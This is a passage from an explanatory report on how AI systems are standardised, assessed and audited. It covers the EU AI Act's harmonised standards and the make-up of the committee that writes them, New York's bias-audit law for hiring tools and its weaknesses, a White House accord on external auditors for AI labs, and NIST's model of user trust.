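Citation gives the standard its legal effect, the presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's request, high-risk systems that conform to a cited standard are presumed to meet the Act's essential requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". The European Parliament and member states can still object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

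The table gives the dates for EN 18286. The final vote date comes from CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the adoption and citation dates come from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Commission's first request for AI standards | May 2023 |
| AI Act enters into force | August 2024 |
| Commission's revised request | 2025 |
| Public enquiry opens | October 2025 |
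| Members' final vote closes | 11 June 2026 |
| CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | 12 July 2026 |
| Citation takes effect | 14 October 2026 |
| Article 17 applies to the listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 |

The Commission made its first request while legislators were still negotiating the Act, so it later had to revise the request to match the final text. The citation will have little practical effect until Article 17 applies.

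### How much does the presumption protect a provider?

A system that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet only the requirements that the standard covers, and a regulator can rebut that presumption with evidence that the system breaches the Act. The Commission therefore overstated the effect of cited standards when it told the Ombudsman that manufacturers who rely on them are "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding law. Under Article 82, regulators can also act against a system that complies with the Act if it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

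The presumption also does not carry over to other laws. James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, bought crushed stone for a youth centre in Dublin, and the building cracked because the stone contained pyrite. In 2016 the EU Court of Justice held that the harmonised standard for such stone was part of EU law, but that the presumption of fitness under the product rules did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the seller had delivered goods of merchantable quality. By the same reasoning, a hiring program could conform to every standard cited under the AI Act and still break discrimination law.

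Providers can prove compliance without following the standards, but few are likely to, because they would have to persuade a regulator without any agreed test. The European Ombudsman's letter opening an inquiry into the AI standards, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, notes that following harmonised standards can in practice be the only way to demonstrate compliance. Makers of some regulated products have an even stronger reason to follow them. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, they can avoid an outside assessment only by applying harmonised standards, or specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for the system itself.

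### The delay

The Commission originally wanted the AI standards by April 2025. In February of that year, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and the way they fitted together. CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline and a later one in August.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes one of them. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then see them "for information and final comments". This probably saved time, but it also meant most experts saw the text when it was hardest to change.

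A regulation dated 8 July 2026 and published in the Official Journal on 24 July postponed the high-risk rules. Its recitals list the late standards, missing guidance and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons. The Commission had proposed that the duties start once it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Legislators instead made those the fixed start dates, so the duties will apply even if the standards are unfinished.

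The duties are in the Act, so in principle companies could have tried to meet them without waiting for standards. Legislators thought this unrealistic, which suggests that they had left much of the Act's practical content to the committee.

The timing will be close again. EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its public enquiry to its citation. According to *AI Risk Management* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, the draft on risk management, prEN 18228, was open for comment in Germany from 11 September to 11 November 2026. That leaves it almost no chance of meeting the end-of-year target. If it takes as long as EN 18286 did, providers will get the cited standard in autumn 2027, only a few months before they have to comply.

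EN 18286 appears to be the only standard listed in the Official Journal under the AI Act so far. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists one other European standard published in 2026 among the committee's major ones. That standard covers the competence of professional AI ethicists, so it doesn't provide a test for AI systems. The committee's workload is growing because the 2026 amendment requires the Commission to request further standards that help companies comply with the Act and product safety law together.

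If the standards aren't delivered, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it wasn't planning to write any at that stage but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance would help companies but wouldn't give them the presumption.

### The first standard tests the company

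A quality management system is a set of procedures a company follows to do its work consistently. EN 18286 specifies such a system for AI providers in any sector. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard "changes everything" and describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle.

In the earlier example, a program missed half the tumours on a hospital's new scanner. A provider with good quality management has a written procedure for testing the program on new equipment, an employee responsible for the test, a record of the result and a rule for what to do if the result is bad. An assessor can check all of this by reading files and interviewing staff.

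But EN 18286 sets no threshold for accuracy or fairness, so the provider decides what counts as a bad result. If it decides that finding half the tumours is tolerable, and records its reasons and the name of the manager who approved them, its documentation could satisfy the standard. The program might still breach the Act's separate requirement of appropriate accuracy, but the standard for that requirement isn't finished.

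This is not a fault in EN 18286, because Article 17 is itself a duty to organise work properly. Good procedures also matter. Without a test on the new scanner, nobody would have known that the program had got worse. A standard of this kind understandably came first. Standards bodies have written rules for quality management since the 1980s, and experts can agree that a company should have a procedure for testing fairness without agreeing on what fairness is.

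The Commission told the Ombudsman that, under its criteria for reviewing harmonised standards, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. A quality management standard can hardly meet this criterion, since it covers how a company works. The Commission cited one anyway, EN 18286, presumably because Article 17 left no alternative.

### Why not use the international standard?

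An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed. ISO and IEC published it in 2023, and companies around the world have been certified to it. Adopting it would have saved the committee work, but the Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and overall objective differed from the Act's.

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, and a company assesses this risk in relation to its own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Suppose a program that ranks applicants rejects most of those over fifty. If nobody is likely to notice, this may be a small risk to the provider's business, but it is a serious one for the applicants.

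The contrast is less sharp in practice, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a company to assess how its AI systems may affect individuals and society. A conscientious provider could therefore find the problem under either standard. But the Commission had to decide what it could presume about every company that conforms, including the less conscientious ones. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), a catalogue entry, describes the standard as helping an organisation use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives". Article 17 requires procedures that ensure compliance with the Act, whether or not this suits the company's objectives.

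CEN has since adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, which may confuse buyers. A European standard becomes a harmonised standard for the AI Act only if it was adopted at the Commission's request, and it creates a presumption of conformity only after it is cited in the Official Journal. A supplier can therefore truthfully advertise a certificate for EN ISO/IEC 42001 that creates no presumption of conformity with the Act.

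### What the draft "trustworthiness framework" covers

The draft standard prEN 18229, the "AI trustworthiness framework", comes closest to testing AI systems themselves. It is built around the Act's requirements, whereas ISO and IEC define trustworthiness as meeting stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. The committee has divided the framework into parts on logging, transparency, human oversight and accuracy.

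The logging part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went out for public enquiry in May 2026. It is based on Article 12 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to automatically record events to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation. The draft groups the events to log by these purposes. It also sets requirements for choosing the events, reconsidering the choice over time, and storing and protecting the logs.

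The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These systems must record when each use started and ended, which database they searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. The draft has a separate clause for each. A standard can turn this duty into a technical test quite well, because an inspector can check the log for, say, the start and end times.

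For most other systems, the provider has to work out which events matter. Suppose a program ranks job applicants and logs each applicant's score and the final decision. If the program starts rejecting twice as many people, the employer can see this in the log. But the employer can't see that most of those rejected belong to an ethnic minority unless it can link the log to data on ethnic origin, which European law protects strictly. The 2026 amendment allows deployers, such as this employer, to process such data when strictly necessary to detect harmful bias, but it doesn't require them to.

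One clause of the draft covers privacy, and another covers events that may indicate risks to fundamental rights. Equality and privacy are both fundamental rights, and in this example they conflict. An inspector can check whether the log contains ethnic origin but can't determine whether that information should be there.

To apply the logging part, a company also needs three other standards: EN 18286, an international standard on logging, and the risk management standard, which is still in draft.

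### Why accuracy is harder

The Commission's review criteria also explain why the part on accuracy is so difficult to write. A harmonised standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, contain reproducible tests and avoid interpreting the legal requirements. These criteria rarely conflict for a load detector, but they do when the law requires "appropriate" accuracy. If the committee decided that a program must find 95 per cent of tumours, it would be interpreting "appropriate". If it told providers to choose a suitable percentage themselves, it would leave considerable room for arbitrary choices.

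The committee could avoid much of this conflict by standardising the measurement and not the pass mark. It could, for example, require providers of diagnostic programs to report the share of tumours their programs find, separately for each type of scanner and with a margin of error. Two laboratories would then get similar results for the same program. The provider in the earlier example could no longer advertise 97 per cent accuracy without also reporting that its program had missed half the tumours.

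This would be a real improvement, but someone would still have to decide whether the reported share was good enough.

### Who sits on the committee?

In the opening letter, the Ombudsman recognises that CEN and CENELEC have to make "not only technical but also broader discretionary choices" about the design and use of high-risk systems, because the Commission asked for standards that reduce risks to fundamental rights. It therefore matters who the experts are and who pays them.

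Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55 per cent of the 143 committee members it counted represented companies or consultancies. In a letter to the group that month, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that the full list of members was longer than the group's.

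A year later, however, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts, citing a March 2025 questionnaire.

The two counts probably cover different people or use different categories, since otherwise both majorities couldn't exist. A self-employed consultant might count as an "independent" in the questionnaire and as a consultancy in the Observatory's report, and a questionnaire covers only the people who answer it. Outsiders can't check, because the results are on a platform that requires a login. The platform's list of members wouldn't be enough either, since it shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The Commission says it holds no official statistics, and the committee's code of conduct discourages experts from revealing who else took part in a discussion.

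Headcounts are a poor measure of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies and receives EU funding, leads the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. ANEC, a consumer organisation, has experts in every working group. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) chairs a group on inclusiveness, which publishes a newsletter about the committee's work (*Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, thirteenth edition, 2026).

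But these organisations have small budgets for the job. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, which has to cover all their work on standards. A large technology company could spend as much on a few engineers. The Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process make it difficult for such groups to contribute.

### Expertise and secrecy

The best defence of industry's role is that standards need people who have built the systems. An engineer who has maintained a ranking program knows, for instance, that its accuracy may fall when employers start describing jobs differently, and that a log can stop recording without anyone noticing. A committee without such people could easily write requirements that sound strict but nobody can test. Providers are also the main users of the standards, so they have a reason to make them workable.

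Corporate Europe Observatory wants rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude AI providers from the committee. That is a good argument against the conflict-of-interest rule, but it doesn't apply to the Observatory's other proposals. Publishing experts' affiliations, consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings would not stop a company's engineers from attending.

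The Commission's main objection to publishing documents is that releasing preparatory material would harm the business of CEN and CENELEC's members, which sell standards. This may be true of a nearly finished draft, but it's hard to see how publishing a list of experts would reduce sales.

There is also a legal dispute about access. In 2024, two non-profit organisations won a case at the Court of Justice over access to standards that mostly concerned toy safety. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because cited standards are part of EU law. The Commission argues that this ruling doesn't extend to drafts and minutes, because they have no legal effect. The European Ombudsman pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court hadn't decided this question.

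The Commission's distinction is legally clear, but it makes public participation difficult. The public gains a right to read a standard only after experts have made the choices in it. Outsiders can comment on the text earlier, during the public enquiry, but they don't learn from it which alternatives the committee rejected or who argued against them.

The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. Her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account, reviews the substance of their standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later, she publicised this request under the heading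 *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The Ombudsman's findings favour the Commission on its supervision of the process. They give Corporate Europe Observatory some support on secrecy, though the Ombudsman can't force the Commission to follow her suggestions. The findings don't settle whether a committee of experts should make value choices at all, however open its meetings are.

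### Leaving the value choices to someone else

Consumer groups have proposed keeping such choices out of standards. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) recommends that EU law specify areas where legislators may not rely on standards, such as defining ethical values or fundamental rights. It also calls for laws detailed enough to leave standards bodies little discretion in interpreting them.

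This would return the choices to elected legislators, who have the best claim to make them. But legislators would then have to decide what accuracy is appropriate for programs that detect tumours, rank job applicants or assess borrowers, which they avoided doing in the AI Act, and revise those decisions as the technology improved. If they kept words such as "appropriate" and merely forbade the committee to interpret them, providers would decide what they mean.

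Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt propose a different solution in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024). They describe three ways for standards bodies to handle questions such as what fairness requires. The first is for a standards body to answer the questions itself, but it has little democratic authority to do that. The second is to write down an existing consensus, which they find one major standards body has usually done. Where people still disagree, though, the resulting standard would be vague, and developers or users would decide what it meant while the public assumed that experts had settled the matter.

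Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt prefer "ethical disclosure by default", in which a standard would specify a minimum set of tests, documents and public reports, and leave the final judgement to people closer to the system's use. For example, the provider of a program that ranks job applicants would have to publish the share of applicants the program selects from each group and how often it wrongly rejects good candidates. An employer, a works council or a regulator could then decide whether those figures were acceptable for the job.

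Requiring every provider to report the same metrics would suit a technical committee, whose members can probably agree on how to calculate a selection rate even if they would never agree on how equal the rates should be. It would give courts statistics that they need and that companies now mostly keep to themselves. Providers would also find it harder to choose a flattering metric.

But a committee has to make some of the value choices itself. If it requires separate figures for men and women but not for people with disabilities, it has decided whose treatment the public can check. It also has to define a "good candidate" before anyone can count wrongful rejections, and past hiring decisions are a doubtful guide.

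Disclosure also depends on someone having both the power and the motive to act on it. A hospital that learns from a report that a program misses half the tumours in images from its scanner has a strong reason not to buy it. An employer may be less troubled by a report that its program rejects too many older applicants, especially if the program is cheap. The applicants would care more, but they have no say in the purchase. Disclosure would therefore work best if legislators or regulators also set some fixed limits for cases where the people who bear the risk can't refuse it.

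The EU could soon include such ideas in law. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, OpenForum Europe, 2026) reports that the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation in October 2026 to replace the 2012 one. The proposals are meant to speed up the system and give smaller companies more representation, according to *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026). More small companies on the committee would balance the influence of large ones, but a small company that sells ranking programs is still a provider, and its interests may differ from those of the applicants its programs rank.

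## What does passing an audit show?

The EU's standards set out what a provider should do, but somebody still has to check that the provider has done it. An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, by the organisation itself or by an outsider. A company that announces that its ranking program has passed one could mean several things, because auditors examine different objects:

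| What the auditor examines | Usual evidence | What a good result can support |
|---|---|---|
| The system's outputs | Scores or decisions for a set of people | On these data, the program selected women 90 per cent as often as men |
| The organisation's processes | Written procedures, records, interviews | The company had a procedure for testing new versions and followed it |
| Compliance with a law | Outputs and records, compared with the legal text | In the auditor's opinion, the company met these provisions on this date |

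A good result in one row is weak evidence for the others. An employer can keep perfect records of a program that rejects good candidates. A program can treat men and women alike even if the company using it would not notice a change. Even a compliance audit, which sounds the most conclusive, covers only the provisions the auditor examined, and a court may interpret them differently.

### New York's impact ratio

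The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has examined the tool's outputs for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023.

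The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Black women:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and a ranking program shortlists 120 of the men and 81 of the women. The selection rates are 120/400 = 30 per cent for men and 81/300 = 27 per cent for women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so the ratio is 1 for men and 0.27/0.30 = 0.90 for women.

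Some programs only score applicants and leave the employer to choose the cutoff. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and compares the share of each group that scored above it. This can miss a large disparity. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1. But the employer may interview only the top 20 applicants, and 18 of those could be men.

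The rules set no pass mark. Local Law 144 would allow an employer to keep using a program with a ratio of 0.3 if it published the figure. Discrimination law would still apply, and American lawyers would compare the ratio with the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio doesn't show which applicants the program rejected. Here is the same shortlist again, with the number of applicants who could have done the job well:

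| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 300 |
| Shortlisted | 120 | 81 |
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants shortlisted | 90 | 60 |

The program rejected 10 per cent of the qualified men and 40 per cent of the qualified women, yet the women's impact ratio is 0.90. The city doesn't require anyone to record who was qualified, and employers would often find that hard to do.

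The ratio also does not show whether the program selects people for reasons related to the job. A program that shortlisted everyone whose telephone number ended in 7 would probably have ratios close to 1 in a large pool of applicants, even though it would be useless. A low ratio can also be justified, as with the fire service's ladder test.

The law also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so an auditor can follow it without looking at age, disability or pregnancy. Such an audit wouldn't measure the age discrimination alleged in the Workday case.

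Small groups can disappear from the results too. The city's rules include a worked example in which the overall ratio for women is 0.979, while the ratio for Native American women is 0.789. The example has only 17 Native American women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to about 0.90. The rules let auditors avoid such unstable ratios by leaving out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, so the smallest minorities may never learn how a program treats them.

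Missing information is a more general problem, because many applicants don't state their race or sex. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, studied 116 audits under the law and found that 83 per cent lacked this information for some applicants. They calculated how far the missing people could change a ratio. If a group has n known applicants, the program selected s of them, and x applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between two extremes:

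s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

The lower limit is the group's selection rate if all the unknown applicants belonged to it and the program rejected them, and the upper limit is the rate if the program selected them all. In the city's worked example, the program selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 52 per cent of white applicants, for a ratio of 0.84. The auditor left out 250 people whose race or sex was unknown. The lower limit for Black applicants is therefore 170/640, or about 27 per cent, and the upper limit is 420/640, or about 66 per cent, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

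These are extreme cases, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues applied the method to real audits, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28 per cent when they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex.

An employer's published impact ratio may not describe its own hiring. The rules allow auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same program, and to use test data when there are too few real applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that some auditors had used scores from a random number generator. In 54 per cent of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access a program,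 what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Since auditors calculate even the impact ratio inconsistently, they are likely to differ more over these decisions.

### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits the way a job seeker might. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (about 5 per cent) and 13 notices to candidates (about 3 per cent).

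The figures don't show how many of the other employers were breaking the law. An employer for which the students found no report may not use such a program, may not have heard of the law, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its program, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have commissioned an audit and chosen not to publish it, sent its notices by email, or put everything on a page the students didn't find. Some of these employers are violating the law, but an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

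The uncertainty comes mostly from the law's scope. The law covers a program only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a program's score 51 per cent of the weight and an interviewer's opinion 49 per cent therefore needs an audit, but one that weights them equally doesn't, even though the software and its errors are the same. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their use of a program, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge the decision.

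This also makes the published results hard to interpret. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that the students found, 96 per cent were above 0.8. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain the high ratios, since an employer with a bad result has a reason to keep it private. The fines can reach $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the people suing.

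Gerchick and colleagues, who searched until November 2024, found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of their audits. This is compatible with Wright's result, although it sounds much worse. Wright's 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, or about 30 per report. If every ratio had an independent 4 per cent chance of being below 0.8, about 70 per cent of such reports would contain at least one. A company could therefore correctly advertise that nearly all its ratios are above the threshold, while a critic could correctly complain that its report shows a disparity.

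### Checking the city's own checks

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". City officials had identified one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

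The city depended on complaints to find violations, but 75 per cent of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. An applicant who suspected a violation could easily have given up, so the small number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the hiring programs. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a larger budget, more staff, a new research division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a reputation for aggressive enforcement. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. These changes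 make cases under Local Law 144 more likely, though the department also has other priorities, such as pricing and subscriptions.

Stricter enforcement should produce more and better reports, but even a perfect audit under the present rules wouldn't show whether a program rejects qualified women.

### Who assesses a system under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act requires an assessment before sale, called a conformity assessment. It is closest to a compliance audit, since it has to establish that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Who carries it out depends on the kind of system:

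| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and education | The provider |
| Listed biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise an outside body |
| AI in products such as lifts and medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own safety law, often an outside body |

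The outside assessors are "notified bodies", organisations that a member state has approved for the job. When a biometric system is intended for police or immigration authorities, a public regulator assesses it instead.

A provider that assesses itself must verify that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examine its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system complies, and check that it designed the AI system and plans to monitor it as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. No outsider has to examine a ranking program before an employer buys it. EN 18286, the standard on quality management, gives the provider something definite to check in the first step. Deciding whether the AI system complies is harder because the standards on accuracy and bias aren't finished.

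The CE mark on a hiring program will therefore show that the provider has taken legal responsibility for a claim about its own product. The mark has some value because regulators can demand the documentation and fine a provider whose system doesn't comply. But a buyer who knows that an outsider inspects lifts might reasonably assume that an outsider has also inspected hiring software with the same mark.

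A recital explains that the Act limits the role of outside bodies at first because few of them have experience with such systems yet. Assessors who don't understand the software could be slow and expensive and still find little. This argument will weaken as auditors gain experience, but they have little opportunity to do so when providers assess themselves.

The provider's duties continue after the sale. Under Article 72, it must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, including data from the employers who use it. It must also report serious incidents, which include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, to a regulator, normally within 15 days. If it substantially modifies the system, it must repeat the conformity assessment. For hiring programs, these duties also start in December 2027.

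Monitoring could reveal problems that an assessment before sale can't, such as a program that begins to reject more women when employers reword their advertisements. However, *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Act doesn't specify how providers should design this monitoring. The paper also discusses a conflict with privacy law. Monitoring for ethnic discrimination needs data on ethnic origin, which the GDPR normally prohibits companies from processing.

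### Counting people without identifying them

Applicants could consent to the use of their data, but the GDPR requires them to do so freely, and someone who wants a job may feel unable to refuse the company offering it. A group of computer scientists, lawyers and staff of the Spanish job site InfoJobs proposes that applicants give their consent to an independent third party instead. The third party would ask only after applicants had received the result of their application, and the employer would take no part in collecting the data.

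The employer and the third party then use multi-party computation, a technique that lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing one another the data. In one simple version, each applicant's answer is 1 for a member of the minority and 0 for anyone else. Software on the applicant's own computer splits the answer into two numbers and sends one to each party. The first number is random, and the second makes the last two digits of the sum equal to the answer. Suppose the employer has shortlisted three people:

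| Applicant | Employer receives | Third party receives | Last two digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 37 | 64 | 01 |
| Majority | 82 | 18 | 00 |
| Minority | 05 | 96 | 01 |
| Last two digits of the total | 24 | 78 | 02 |

Each party adds up its own column, and they exchange only the totals. The totals are 24 and 78, which add up to 102, and the last two digits, 02, show that the shortlist includes two members of the minority. The employer can't tell which two, because the numbers it holds look random. If the two parties do the same for everyone who applied, they can work out selection rates and an impact ratio. The method fails if the parties secretly share their columns, which is one reason the third party has to be independent.

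Adding random noise to the published statistics also protects privacy, but it can make the figures for a job with thirty applicants unreliable, whereas multi-party computation gives the exact count. He and colleagues tried their approach on a real employment platform with more than 10 million candidates. The Boston Women's Workforce Council already uses multi-party computation to measure pay gaps without seeing each employer's payroll.

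Exact arithmetic doesn't help if few applicants answer. Those who distrust the system may decline, and He and colleagues warn that the resulting samples could be small and biased, like the incomplete data in New York. A result can also reveal private information by itself. If only one person is on the shortlist, the total shows whether she belongs to the minority. He and colleagues therefore recommend telling users how many candidates they need for a meaningful figure.

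The law has changed since they designed the protocol. They describe the AI Act's exception for detecting bias as covering only the development of a system, but the 2026 amendment extended it to deployers, so employers now have another legal route. Still, an employer might struggle to argue that it strictly needed to see people's ethnicity if it could measure a disparity without doing so.

### Hiring the auditor before writing the criteria

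Six American companies are about to hire auditors for a much broader task. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, in the words of a Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). The agreement is part of a voluntary accord with the Trump administration.

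The timetable in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, doesn't include the criteria an audit needs. By 31 December, each company must also form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical safety controls. The minimum standards for those controls aren't due until 31 January 2027. By then, an independent committee of each company's board should also have met to review compliance. The commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

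The criteria are therefore most likely to be the companies' own, since the January standards are "internal". An auditor who used them could report that a company had kept its promises, which would be useful because outsiders can seldom check what happens inside these companies. But it would be an audit of processes, and a company with modest standards could pass more easily than one with ambitious ones.

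The White House says the controls should keep models from accessing digital systems "in unexpected ways". To test this, an auditor would need to know which kinds of access the company expects, how many attempts to observe and how many violations to tolerate. The US standards institute's framework doesn't set such thresholds.

One advantage of hiring the auditors first is that they could see how each company works and object to weak standards before it adopts them. But an auditor who helps to write the standards will later have to judge its own advice. New York's law bars anyone who helped to develop or distribute a hiring program from auditing it, and the accord would benefit from a similar rule. It would also benefit from requiring auditors to publish their criteria along with their conclusions, so that readers could tell what a company had passed.

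### Do audits lend companies credibility they haven't earned?

Critics call this "audit washing", and there are examples in New York. One software vendor wrote that its bias audit ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but Gerchick and colleagues found that the public version of the audit didn't report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor declared that programs had "passed", including some for which the vast majority of applicants had no recorded race or sex. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a program in any respect.

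These auditors were not obviously frauds, and most were probably doing what the rules asked. But the audited company, or its supplier, usually chooses and pays the auditor. The city's rules forbid auditors from having a financial interest in either, though auditors can still hope to be hired again the next year.

An experiment with polluting factories suggests how much this matters. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Bias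 is harder to measure than smoke, so an auditor of hiring software could more easily be lenient.

The best evidence in favour of audits comes from researchers whom the companies didn't hire. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test about a year later, all three companies had released new versions, and errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Two other companies, which the first audit hadn't named, had error rates of 31 and 23 per cent for darker-skinned women. Five companies are too few to prove that publicity caused the improvement, but publicity seems the most likely explanation.

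The audits in New York have also exposed faults, though less dramatically. More than half of those that Gerchick and colleagues collected showed a disparity that would interest a discrimination lawyer, and before the law took effect the public would have seen few of these figures. The researchers could criticise the audits only because employers had to publish them. The Comptroller's review was also an audit, and the public body it examined hadn't chosen its auditor. It found at least 17 potential problems where the city had found one.

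The charge is fair against the conclusions that companies draw from audits, but much weaker against the practice of auditing. A ratio of 0.90 is useful information about whom a program selected if readers can also see how many people are missing from it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file their audits in a public register, keep old versions available and follow common guidelines before declaring that a program has passed. These steps wouldn't require a better fairness metric. Paying auditors from a common fund, as in Gujarat, would probably do more, but employers could no longer choose their auditors.

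## Do people trust the systems that deserve it?

An audit may show that a hiring program selects men and women at similar rates, but applicants may never hear of the audit or may not believe it. *Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (Stanton and Jensen, 2021), a draft report from NIST, the US standards institute, examines what makes people trust an AI system. It starts from the idea that a system's real qualities affect a user's trust only as far as the user perceives them, and it expresses that trust as an equation.

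### The NIST equation

Let u be the user, s the system and a the task:

T(u, s, a) = UTP(u) × PST(u, s, a)

UTP is "user trust potential", a person's general readiness to trust AI, which may depend on age, personality or experience with other systems. PST is the trustworthiness she perceives in this system for this task. It is also a product:

PST = UX × PTT

UX is a score for user experience, such as how quickly and easily she can get things done. PTT, perceived technical trustworthiness, is a sum over nine characteristics:

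PTT = Σ pᵢ × sᵢ, where pᵢ = qᵢ / Σq and sᵢ = mᵢ / r

Stanton and Jensen treat trust as a number between 0 and 1, the likelihood that the user will trust the system with the task. The user rates how much each characteristic matters from 1 to 10 (q). Dividing that rating by the total of her ratings gives the first factor, p, which is the characteristic's share of importance. The second factor, s, represents whether the characteristic is good enough, and equals its measured value m divided by the risk r, which runs from 1 (low) to 10 (high).

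In one example, a doctor in a critical care unit uses a diagnostic program, and the risk is 10. In the other, a student on a college campus uses a program that picks music, and the risk is 2.

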